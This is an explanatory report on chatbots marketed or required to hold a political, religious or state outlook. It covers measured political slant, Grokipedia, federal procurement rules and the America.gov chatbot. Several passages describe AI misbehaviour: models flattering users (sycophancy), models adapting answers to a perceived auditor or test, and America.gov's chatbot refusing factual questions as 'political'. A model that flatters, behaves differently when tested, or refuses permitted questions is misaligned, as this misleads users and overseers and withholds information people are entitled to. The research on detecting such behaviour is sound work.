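# Ideologically positioned chatbots, and what competition on values leaves unchanged

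## What are ideologically positioned chatbots, and what do their makers promise?

An ideologically positioned chatbot is an AI chatbot that its maker markets as holding a particular political, cultural or religious outlook, or that a state requires to respect one. Like ChatGPT, it answers questions, drafts text and looks things up. The best-known example is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Smaller ones include Arya, from the social network Gab; Truth Search AI, from Donald Trump's network Truth Social; and a Christian chatbot from Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen also count because Chinese regulations require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

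Someone who picks a chatbot for its outlook also picks the company behind it, which will keep their conversations, decide what to do with them and make money somehow. The rest of this report is about whether choosing a chatbot for its values also gives people any choice about those other things.

### Four kinds, four sorts of promise

Musk sells Grok as the antidote to "woke" AI. He first spoke of building a chatbot called "TruthGPT", and he launched xAI in July 2023. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* quotes him describing the company's aim as "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". He argued that political correctness in rival models could be "deadly". In February 2025 he introduced the Grok 3 model as "based", which Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025) explained as slang for letting your truth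 show regardless of what others think. Fox News quoted Katie Miller, a talk-show host and former adviser to the government cost-cutting office DOGE, who called truth-seeking Grok's best feature and recommended the chatbot to the US military.

Musk promises accuracy and accuses his competitors of having given it up. None of this is strictly a promise of right-wing answers. *AI's Political Architecture*, a Free Systems newsletter essay on political bias in AI, notes that he has even vowed to make Grok "politically neutral".

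Andrew Torba, the chief executive of Gab, presents the right-wing slant of its chatbot, Arya, as a selling point. He complained that every AI system Gab had tried leaned liberal, and he called on fellow Christians to join the "AI arms race" and build "a based AI", as Thalen reported in *‘Based AI’*. In a later email to Gab's users, which the campaign group Blue Square Alliance has published in part, Torba boasted that Arya is the only model that reliably lands in the "right-wing quadrant" of the political compass, a quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study of seven chatbots, describes Arya and Truth Search AI as products of conservative social media companies that want to counter the liberal bias of mainstream chatbots.

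Makers of religious chatbots appeal to religious belief. Patrick Gelsinger, Gloo's executive chairman and the former head of the chipmaker Intel, has said his mission is to build technology that would "hasten the coming of Christ's return", according to Particle.news' *Ex-Intel Chief Patrick Gelsinger Leads Christian AI Push at Gloo*. Gloo's customers are mostly churches and ministries, so the person using the chatbot is often not the person who chose it. Religious and partisan chatbots can overlap. Torba, for example, addresses his customers as both Christians and conservatives.

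Chinese law determines the outlook of DeepSeek, from the company of the same name, and Qwen, from the technology group Alibaba. The Chinese state requires every company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public to promise this outlook. A programmer in Brazil may choose either chatbot for its price or quality without thinking about official doctrine.

### How many people use them

The four kinds differ enormously in size, though the available counts do not all measure the same thing. In January 2026 xAI put the combined monthly audience of Grok and the social network X at about 600 million, which does not separate Grok's users from people who use only X. Alibaba announced in the same month that its Qwen app had passed 100 million monthly users. The Chinese data firm QuestMobile counted more than 30 million daily users for DeepSeek in early February 2025, when excitement over its first successful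 app was at its peak. All three figures are old for this market and give only an order of magnitude.

The others are far smaller. Gab had an estimated 100,000 active users and 5 million accounts in 2022, according to *Gab (social network)*, an online encyclopedia entry on Surf Wiki. Those figures cover the whole network and predate Arya. If the estimate is roughly right, Qwen has about a thousand times as many monthly users as Gab has active users. Gloo says it serves more than 140,000 leaders of churches, ministries and nonprofits, according to Particle.news. That figure counts customers for all its products, so the chatbot's reach could be larger if their congregations use it, or much smaller if few people open it. Truth Search AI draws on Truth Social's membership, but it is unclear how many members use it.

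Most people who use chatbots with an ideology use Grok or the Chinese models. Arya and Gloo matter more as test cases, because their makers had strong reasons to do things differently from Silicon Valley.

### How a chatbot is made

Every chatbot starts from a base model, a large model that a company has trained on general text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. The choice of text already biases the model. The Brookings researchers trace part of the liberal lean of mainstream chatbots to training data from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Few companies can afford to train their own base model, so small makers usually start from someone else's.

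The developer then fine-tunes the base model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Often people rate competing answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they preferred, so the choice of raters and the instructions they follow affect how the model behaves. Fine-tuning costs far less than the first stage, and it can shift the opinions a model expresses across many topics at once.

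An even easier method is to edit the system prompt, the standing plain-language instructions that the provider puts before every conversation and that the user normally never sees. A provider can rewrite it in minutes. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response "idiotic" and promised a fix by morning. The next day's version named low birth rates. The Brookings researchers think fine-tuning is the most likely cause of Grok's changes in this period, but a few new lines in the system prompt could also have changed this one answer overnight.

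Retrieval means fetching documents from a chosen collection and giving them to the model to use in its answer. A church can point a chatbot at its catechism, and a news company can point one at friendly outlets. Truth Search AI, which runs on the commercial search engine Perplexity, seems to work this way. The Brookings team found little sign of political fine-tuning, but the chatbot cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets, whatever the question. Some citations had almost nothing to do with the question, such as an article about the Chinese Communist Party in an answer about public funding for broadcasters.

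Safeguards are the training, filters and rules that a provider uses to stop a chatbot from producing dangerous, illegal or abusive content. They overlap with the other stages, since a provider can add one through fine-tuning, a line in the system prompt or a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. The overlap matters for makers who advertise freedom from Silicon Valley's filters, because the same layer may contain both a rule against insulting a religion and a rule against explaining how to make a nerve agent.

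### Stated values and commercial dimensions

A provider's stated values are what it says its chatbot believes, favours or refuses on moral, political or religious matters. All the promises quoted above are of this sort. The commercial dimensions are how a provider earns from its users and treats them, and four of them need checking for every product:

- Training on chats: whether the provider uses people's conversations to improve its models, and whether they can refuse.
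- Retention: how long it keeps those conversations, and whether deleting one really removes it.
- Advertising: whether it sells advertisers access to its users, and whether what people type helps to select the adverts.
- Pursuit of engagement: whether it designs the product to raise engagement, meaning how long and how often people use it, by the provider's own measurements.

Price belongs with these, chiefly because a subscription can take the place of advertising.

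The worry is extraction, which here means that a provider takes more time or data from users than they would choose to give if they fully understood the downsides. Taking data or holding attention is not wrong in itself, since people give both every day in exchange for useful services.

The two groups overlap in places. If a company declares privacy a moral principle, its stated values commit it to a commercial practice. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice, is also hard to classify. It looks like a fault in the answers, but a provider may profit from it if flattered users come back more often. A chatbot that its maker advertises as sharing the customer's convictions will also agree with that customer often, even when nobody intended it to flatter. The distinction still holds for most purposes. For example, xAI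 could change Grok's answers on immigration without changing its privacy policy.

### Why the market arose

Conservatives had been complaining about left-leaning chatbots for some time when Google's Gemini model generated images that changed the race of historical figures, including America's founders and Nazi soldiers. The images gave a vivid example of the alleged bias to many people who had never read a study of it. The Brookings researchers suggest that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias in training.

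The complaint was not purely partisan. The political scientists behind Free Systems' essay showed chatbots' answers on contested questions to a representative sample of Americans, who saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the major models of late summer 2025, including Grok. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that read as unslanted, which is less encouraging for anyone who wants to sell a chatbot with the opposite slant. The survey partly supports Brookings' claim that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs, since Republicans rated Republican-leaning answers higher than other respondents did. Probably most people want a neutral assistant and a minority wants one that shares their beliefs. That minority is a large enough market for a company of Gab's size but would not be for xAI, which may be one reason Musk talks about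 truth while Torba talks about quadrants.

### The federal order against "woke AI"

President Trump took up the complaint on 23 July 2025, when he signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He said at the time that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order is narrower than this rhetoric because it governs only what federal agencies buy, and its preamble acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

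The order allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Diversity, equity and inclusion is the only dogma the order names.

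Read literally, the second principle should be a bigger problem for Gab than for OpenAI, since Torba openly advertises a partisan model. Gab might still qualify for the exception, which lets vendors comply by being open about a model's judgments, for instance by disclosing the system prompt or evaluation results. But an advertisement is not documentation, and Blue Square Alliance found no public information on how Gab had trained or moderated its chatbot.

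The guidance followed on 11 December 2025, when Vought (2025), director of the White House budget office, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules to comply. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable-use policy, technical summaries of the model, user guides and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask about system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. The last of these is directly relevant to DeepSeek and Qwen. The memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) objected that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and barely applies to existing contracts.

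The contract language has since softened. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, proposed a clause that barred contractors from embedding partisan judgments through the selection of training data, fine-tuning, retrieval or system prompts. The law firm Venable described the draft in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of it, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final version took effect on 19 October. According to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from it, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards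 accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model whenever it chooses. Formal rulemaking is still to come.

The political argument has not softened with the contracts. On 1 December 2026 Vice President JD Vance told an audience at Samford University in Alabama that the makers of nearly every powerful model were "extremely secular" and "extremely progressive", and that they would embed their worldview in every answer. He made a "possible exception" for Musk, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). As an example, he claimed that Anthropic's model Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or sex. Molloy replied in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and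 Well* (The New Republic, 2026) that Musk is the one who has been caught pushing his politics into a chatbot. Vance also asked whom these machines answer to, but he went on to discuss the control of information and free speech rather than business models.

The order has the same limits. Both of its principles concern the content of answers, and neither its text nor Vought's guidance sets terms for training on users' conversations, how long companies keep them, advertising or engagement.

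The government bargains over data when it buys AI for itself. GSA's June draft prohibited contractors from using government data to train models or for commercial purposes, according to a summary by PubKGroup, a publisher of government contracting news. The final clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Members of the public who open an account with Grok or Arya have no such clause and accept the company's terms.

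## Do these chatbots give politically different answers?

In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six chatbots, including Grok and Arya, contested political questions from research at Dartmouth College and Stanford University. The newspaper sorted each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leaned furthest left, giving only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did so in 70% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, with Claude giving both sides in the other 57%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and never argued only for the right.

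Grok 4.3 behaved unlike any of these. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) puts its answers at 40% left-only, 27% both and 33% right-only. The sample is too small to support both outlets' claim that even Grok leans left. GPT-5.5's one right-only answer was about 3% of its total, so each model must have answered about 30 questions. Grok therefore gave roughly 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones, and if one answer had switched sides, the two sides would have tied. The more solid finding is that Grok argued only for the right about ten times, while Claude and Gemini never did. Grok also took a side in almost three quarters of its answers, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's vow to make it politically neutral.

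Gab's chief executive boasts that Arya lands in the "right-wing quadrant", but half its answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The Decoder reports that it argued for the left 12 times as often as for the right. By this measure, Arya gave more one-sidedly liberal answers than Claude did.

### The thirty-word limit

The Post told the chatbots to write no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14-year-old. Few people use chatbots that way, and 30 words leave little room for a second point of view. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critic on the forum LessWrong reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With the newspaper's instructions, the critic got figures close to the newspaper's, and then relaxed the conditions step by step.

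| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The critic counted a question as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One fringe question was whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Most Republicans would also say no, so a chatbot that argues against conquest has not shown liberal bias. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy, and it presumably got credit for balance.

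A reader pointed out in the comments that a chatbot could present both sides every time and still recommend the left-wing policy every time. The critic therefore had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers for overall leaning. They rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers as at least somewhat left of centre, though only about one in ten was solidly left. They rated 81% of Claude's answers as even-handed and 16% as centre-left. So the Post's format accounts for much of GPT-5.5's 80%, but a milder lean remains without it.

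Those finer scores call for some caution because both judges came from the companies whose models they were grading. Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who wrote the Free Systems essay, warns that AI ratings of slant often differ from what ordinary Americans perceive. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, but those labels record only which sides an answer mentioned. The critic did not rerun Grok or Arya, so those two might also have looked more balanced if allowed to give longer answers.

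### What readers notice

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs. Readers, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. The researchers chose questions about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty, so that readers would not mistake facts for bias.

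*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers judged models from eight companies and found that xAI's had the second strongest left-leaning slant, behind only OpenAI's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. When the team repeated the exercise on models from late summer 2025, Grok was the most left-slanted of all, though Musk had introduced Grok 3 as "based" that February.

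DeepSeek went from near neutral in that research to 70% left-only in the Post's test. A newer model, a different scoring method and the 30-word limit could each explain some of the change, but the two results alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

### A nudge to the right

In March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, published an analysis that seemed to contradict the finding that Grok leans left. Grok steered users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left, according to Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left*. Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, and had each chatbot discuss them with simulated users, also language models. He gave half of these users personas based on real Americans' beliefs, and the other half no stated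 politics.

The nudge was a calculation. James Rosen-Birch, who criticised the analysis in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch averaged the simulated user's opening position and the chatbot's response, with weights of 80% and 20%. If *u* is the user's position and *m* the chatbot's, the user ends up at:

0.8*u* + 0.2*m* = *u* + 0.2(*m* − *u*)

Every user therefore moves a fifth of the way towards the chatbot. On a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), a chatbot at +2 would move a user at −8 to −6, and a user at +8 to +6.8. Burn-Murdoch's main conclusion, that chatbots draw partisans away from the extremes, follows almost automatically from this formula as long as the chatbots are not extreme.

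Rosen-Birch objected that the 20% weight came from research on chatbots instructed to persuade people, which ordinary chatbots are not. He also doubted that we can learn much about people from how one language model reacts to another. Both are good reasons to distrust any forecast of how chatbots will affect public opinion. They are weaker reasons to distrust the ranking of the chatbots, because the same weight applies to all of them and only *m* differs.

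The Post, the Financial Times and the political quizzes that many researchers use all measure different things. Suppose a chatbot is asked about the minimum wage, explains both sides and then recommends a modest rise. The Post would count the answer as balanced. A quiz would record a left-leaning opinion. Burn-Murdoch's method would show a leftward nudge for most users but a rightward one for someone who wanted to double the minimum wage. So Gemini can give both sides in 93% of its answers and still be rated centre-left.

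The two results for Grok are closer than they sound. The Post found a near tie, with left-only answers exceeding right-only ones by about 7 percentage points, and Burn-Murdoch placed Grok only moderately to the right. Both tests put it to the right of GPT and DeepSeek. Gemini had about the same gap as Grok in the Post's test, but Gemini balanced nearly every answer, while Grok argued for the left on some questions and for the right on others.

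### What the quizzes add, and what critics say

Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in 2025, and Arya's results fit how it is marketed. The Pew Research Center's quiz classed it as a "faith and flag conservative", the category furthest to the right, and Arya rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. The researchers asked every question three times, and Arya's answers varied on 42.5% of them. Truth Search AI scored on the left in both quizzes despite its conservative sources. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass since earlier testing, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

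Arya's two results may both be right. Gab could have trained Arya to pick the conservative option from a list without much changing the arguments it makes when writing freely. Gab may also have altered the model in the months between the tests.

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) criticises quizzes for restricting what a model can express and for bearing little resemblance to real conversations. A model may also recognise a quiz item as a test and answer differently. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) attributes part of the measured political lean to models adapting their answers to whoever they infer is asking.

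Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether models' quiz answers predict their positions on actual laws. He gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models tended to agree more with members who were further to the left. He then asked nine leading models to vote in 48 real Swiss referenda, and the leftward lean largely disappeared. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. Barmettler compares the models to "cautious civil servants". Swiss referenda differ from American arguments about abortion or guns, but his results are a good reason not to assume that a model's quiz score predicts which laws it would support.

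The effect of a chatbot's slant also depends on what people ask it, which better test questions cannot reveal. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an older essay on the blog AI Snake Oil, complains that outside researchers have no way to see this. The companies can see what people ask, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics that the company designed to resemble real use. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. That is plausible, and it fits with the sharp fall in one-sided answers once the LessWrong critic dropped the Post's instructions. But OpenAI used its own model as the judge, and Hall argues that the public has little reason to trust companies' evaluations of themselves.

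### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by Grok, which xAI launched in October 2025. Musk has called Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and presents Grokipedia as the more neutral alternative. Any deliberate outlook should be easier to see in Grokipedia than in a chat, because xAI controls the encyclopedia's subjects, format and instructions, while a chat user chooses the subject and can push back.

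*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles on members of governments around the world. Four models rated each article's bias for or against its subject on a five-point scale. They rated Grokipedia articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia articles 30% of the time. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral.

To see who benefited, the team matched each politician with experts' scores for their party on nine dimensions of ideology. In Grokipedia, politicians' ratings were 0.22 points more favourable for each standard deviation their party was further to the right on economics. Politicians from parties that support LGBT equality were treated slightly less favourably in Grokipedia and slightly more favourably in Wikipedia. Those from parties committed to democratic norms also did well in Grokipedia. Ideology explained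 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's. The judges differed greatly in strictness, with Claude rating 25% of articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%. The researchers did not check the ratings against those of human readers.

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Wikipedia and Grokipedia. They used a classifier that estimates the probability that a sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. They defined a biography's lean as the average difference between the two. In one example, Wikipedia reports only that Ohio governor Mike DeWine signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that a conservative wrote Grokipedia's version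 at close to 100%.

In their first sample, from February 2026, 89% of the Republican biographies leaned further right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Among Democrats 53% did, and the average hardly moved. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the researchers could relate the shift to a standard ideology score that runs from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative:

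shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

Grokipedia tended to move politicians with scores more liberal than about −0.3 to the left and everyone else to the right. Democrats fall on both sides of that score, so their shifts cancelled out. For the same difference in ideology between two politicians, the difference in lean was about twice as large in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. They found no sign that Grokipedia was more favorable to Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money.

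The two studies' findings are not fully consistent. If Grok wrote about everybody as a supporter would, it should describe socially liberal politicians favourably, but Vlahos and colleagues found the opposite. They studied politicians from many countries and measured favour towards the subject rather than the author's apparent politics, so both patterns could be real. Koch and Posztos also acknowledge that their classifier cannot distinguish an author who takes sides from one who describes a partisan's positions. They could not say whether another company's model would have written the biographies the same way.

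Even so, Grokipedia shows a more consistent difference than Grok's chat answers do. Each team studied more than a thousand biographies and found that a politician's ideology affects the portrayal more in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos add that AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its slant can reach people who have never used an xAI product.

### Why slant is hard to shift

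Grok still sounds like other chatbots on many subjects, even though Musk has been clear about what he dislikes in them. Shared training text partly explains this, since xAI needs the same enormous supply of writing from the web as its competitors. The Decoder suggests that xAI may also have trained Grok on other chatbots' outputs, which would pass on some of their opinions along with their skills.

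Fine-tuning makes the chatbots' answers more alike, because developers reward similar qualities. The LessWrong critic points out that developers want models to rely on credible institutions, avoid harm and suit users in many countries, all of which can sound liberal to an American. The critic also cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, in which models rewarded only for truthfulness still leaned modestly left. More speculatively, the critic thinks that training against racist abuse may make models wary of ordinary conservative positions, because the two often appear together online. Companies would be reluctant to give up that training after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025.

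A model's politics can still change. According to Brookings, The New York Times put the same questions to the May and July 2025 versions of Grok and found that more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matches Musk's public views. The Decoder reads this as a sign that someone intervened on that topic. A provider can change particular answers quickly, but it seems much harder to give a model a consistent conservative outlook that extends to questions it wasn't trained on.

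Moving a model towards neutrality is easier. When Westwood and colleagues told models to take a neutral stance, readers saw less slant in the answers, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

### Spotting a changed system prompt

In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, because of a change to its system prompt that xAI never published. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test that lets outsiders detect such changes from a chatbot's answers alone.

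The tester asks a few open questions on a sensitive topic many times, stores the answers, and does the same later. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tester measures how similar the averages of the two batches are. Chatbots vary their wording anyway, so some difference is normal. To find out how much, the tester repeatedly reassigns the answers to each question between the two batches at random, measuring the similarity each time. If the real batches are less alike than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the chatbot has probably changed.

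Kröger and Barkett tried this on models from OpenAI and Anthropic by adding religious beliefs or belief in a conspiracy theory to the system prompt. The test gave the right verdict in 95% to 100% of cases, even when the prompt told the model not to mention the conspiracy theory. They also took the system prompt xAI publishes for Grok 4 and wrote a version with a conservative Christian outlook. The test was right in all 50 comparisons.

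The method detects only that something has changed. Even correcting a typo in the prompt may trigger it, so someone still has to read the answers and judge whether their politics changed. It also needs a record from before the change, and the study did not cover changes made through fine-tuning or retrieval. Still, anyone who had been sampling Grok's answers in July 2025 would have had a good chance of catching an overnight edit to its prompt.

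### How large the difference is

Grok gives politically different answers from ChatGPT. The difference is clearest in Grokipedia and on a few subjects that matter to Musk, and much less consistent in ordinary conversation. DeepSeek's answers to American political questions resemble GPT's, and its distinctive restrictions appear mainly on subjects the Chinese state censors. The evidence on Arya is thin and contradictory. It consists of two quizzes on which the chatbot often changed its answers and one short test that placed it on the left.

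Mainstream chatbots differ from one another more than Grok differs from ChatGPT. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 40 percentage points more often than Grok and 73 points more often than Gemini. A conservative tired of one-sided liberal answers would have done better with Gemini, which Google does not market on its politics, than with Grok or Arya. Asking ChatGPT to argue both sides might also have helped.

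## Who makes the models that ideological chatbots run on?

Among the American companies that market a chatbot by its outlook, only xAI clearly trains its own base model. Truth Social gets its answers from Perplexity, and it is unclear which model Arya runs on. The US government, which launched a chatbot at America.gov in September 2026, uses models from Google and xAI. A provider that relies on someone else's model can still change a lot about its chatbot but has to accept the supplier's decisions about the rest.

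### What each layer costs

The table starts with what the user sees and works down. The costs are rough figures for a small company. The app store comes last because phone apps normally need one, whoever made the model.

| Layer | What the provider can change | Rough cost | What it must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and app | Name, design, price and promises | Thousands of dollars upwards | Very little |
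| System prompt | Persona, tone, stated opinions, subjects to avoid | Almost nothing | The model may ignore or only half follow the instructions |
| Retrieval | Which sources the model reads and cites | About a cent per question | How the model interprets what it reads |
| Fine-tuning | Opinions and habits across many subjects | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | The base model's knowledge, gaps and much of its outlook |
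| Base model | Training text, size, languages | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars | The supply of text and chips |
| Cloud and chips | Where the model runs and who can see the traffic | A few dollars per chip per hour to rent, billions to own at xAI's scale | The chipmaker's prices and the host's rules |
| App store | Little beyond the app's own page | $99 a year at Apple, plus up to 30% of sales | Content rules and the risk of removal |

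Training the base model is the most expensive step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek put the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 from, at about $5.6 million, excluding research, earlier experiments and chip purchases. Few companies of Gab's size could afford even that, and those that could would probably end up with a worse model than one they could get for free.

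A small provider can get a model in two ways. It can pay to use one through an API, which lets its software send questions to the supplier's computers and receive answers. Or it can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it up, and run it on computers it chooses.

A supplier can cut off a customer who rents its model. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips, because OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning. DeepSeek could not cut off someone who had downloaded R1, which it released under a licence that allows almost any use.

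### Truth Search AI and its sources

Trump Media, the company behind Truth Social, opened a public test of Truth Search AI on 6 August 2025. Its launch announcement named Perplexity as the supplier and quoted Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, who was "excited to partner with Truth Social" (Trump Media, 2025). When reporters asked about the chatbot's sources, Perplexity described a more distant relationship. Its spokesperson said Truth Social was an API customer like tens of thousands of other developers and would be responsible for any limits on sources, according to Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025). Perplexity lets API customers choose which websites the model may draw on. Truth Social mentioned no such limits in its announcement, and Trump Media did not respond to Axios.

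Axios put seven questions to Truth Social's Truth Search AI and to Perplexity's public website. Most were about politics, such as why Trump was impeached and whether he lost the 2020 election, and one was about whether the new "Naked Gun" film was good. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven of Truth Search AI's answers. Its other sources were Fox Business, The Washington Times and The Epoch Times. Perplexity's website cited sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, and the two sets of sources did not overlap.

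The answers were mostly similar, perhaps because the model had already learned about these events in training, or because Fox's news reports contain the same basic facts as everyone else's. Seven questions, most of them factual, are not enough to distinguish these explanations. But Truth Search AI also came out on the left in the Brookings opinion quizzes, so using conservative sources does not seem to have changed the model's outlook much. The choice of sources matters more to readers who click through to them, since they will find only conservative outlets.

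The model Perplexity supplies to Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, may be built on another company's model. In February 2025 Perplexity announced that it had built a new version of Sonar, the model it rents to developers, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3. Perplexity has rented out other models too, and it is unclear which one Truth Social chose. If it chose the standard one, its users' questions go to a model that Meta trained and Perplexity adapted.

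### America.gov and the president

Trump unveiled America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single place to ask about passports, benefits and other federal services. The government does not use politics to market its chatbot, but the same administration had ordered "woke" AI out of federal purchasing. The chatbot shows how much control even a very powerful customer has over other companies' models.

The General Services Administration operates America.gov, and the National Design Studio, a White House team, built it (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). The site does not prominently name its models, but Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, told CNBC that it runs on Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok. How the government bought them was unclear at launch, and the White House did not immediately answer questions about the contracts, according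 to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026).

Gebbia also said that changes to government websites would reach the chatbot immediately. That points to retrieval, because retraining a model after every page edit would be impractical. The collection covers about 29,000 government websites. Gebbia's statement that the chatbot was "trained specifically on one official source of truth: The United States Government" sounds more like a new base model, or at least fine-tuning.

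Many of those websites contradict the president. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press story, collects examples from launch day. The chatbot answered that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the 2020 result, that the Constitution bars Trump from a third term, and that recent warming comes largely from burning fossil fuels. It also used the name "Department of Defense", which Trump had tried to replace with "Department of War" because he considered the old name "woke".

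While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election again, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply about his impeachments and felony convictions. The next morning Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, also got refusals when she asked about the election, the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace, though some of her colleagues were still told that Joe Biden had won. By the time she published that afternoon, the chatbot was answering her questions again.

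It is unclear whether anyone changed the instructions. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that questions like these might be so close to what a model treats as too political that it answers them only some of the time, by chance. Gemini and Grok may also differ in what they treat as too political. The site may store an answer for up to two hours and give it to the next person who types the same words. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, accepted that chance could be responsible but said the site's guardrails might also be aligning its answers with what Trump or his party wants.

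The timing makes a deliberate change plausible. Stored answers can spread a refusal, but a model or a filter has to produce it first, and the first refusals appeared within hours of embarrassing headlines, on several subjects at once. But the chatbot later started answering again, and it never completely stopped contradicting Trump. On 30 September it still rejected his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). If someone did add an instruction, it was probably to avoid politics rather than to agree with the president.

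That would also have been easy, because a provider can make a rented model refuse a subject with one line in the system prompt. Getting Gemini or Grok to assert reliably that Trump won in 2020 would be much harder, because the government would be working against both the models' training and its own agencies' documents.

### What cheap fine-tuning achieved

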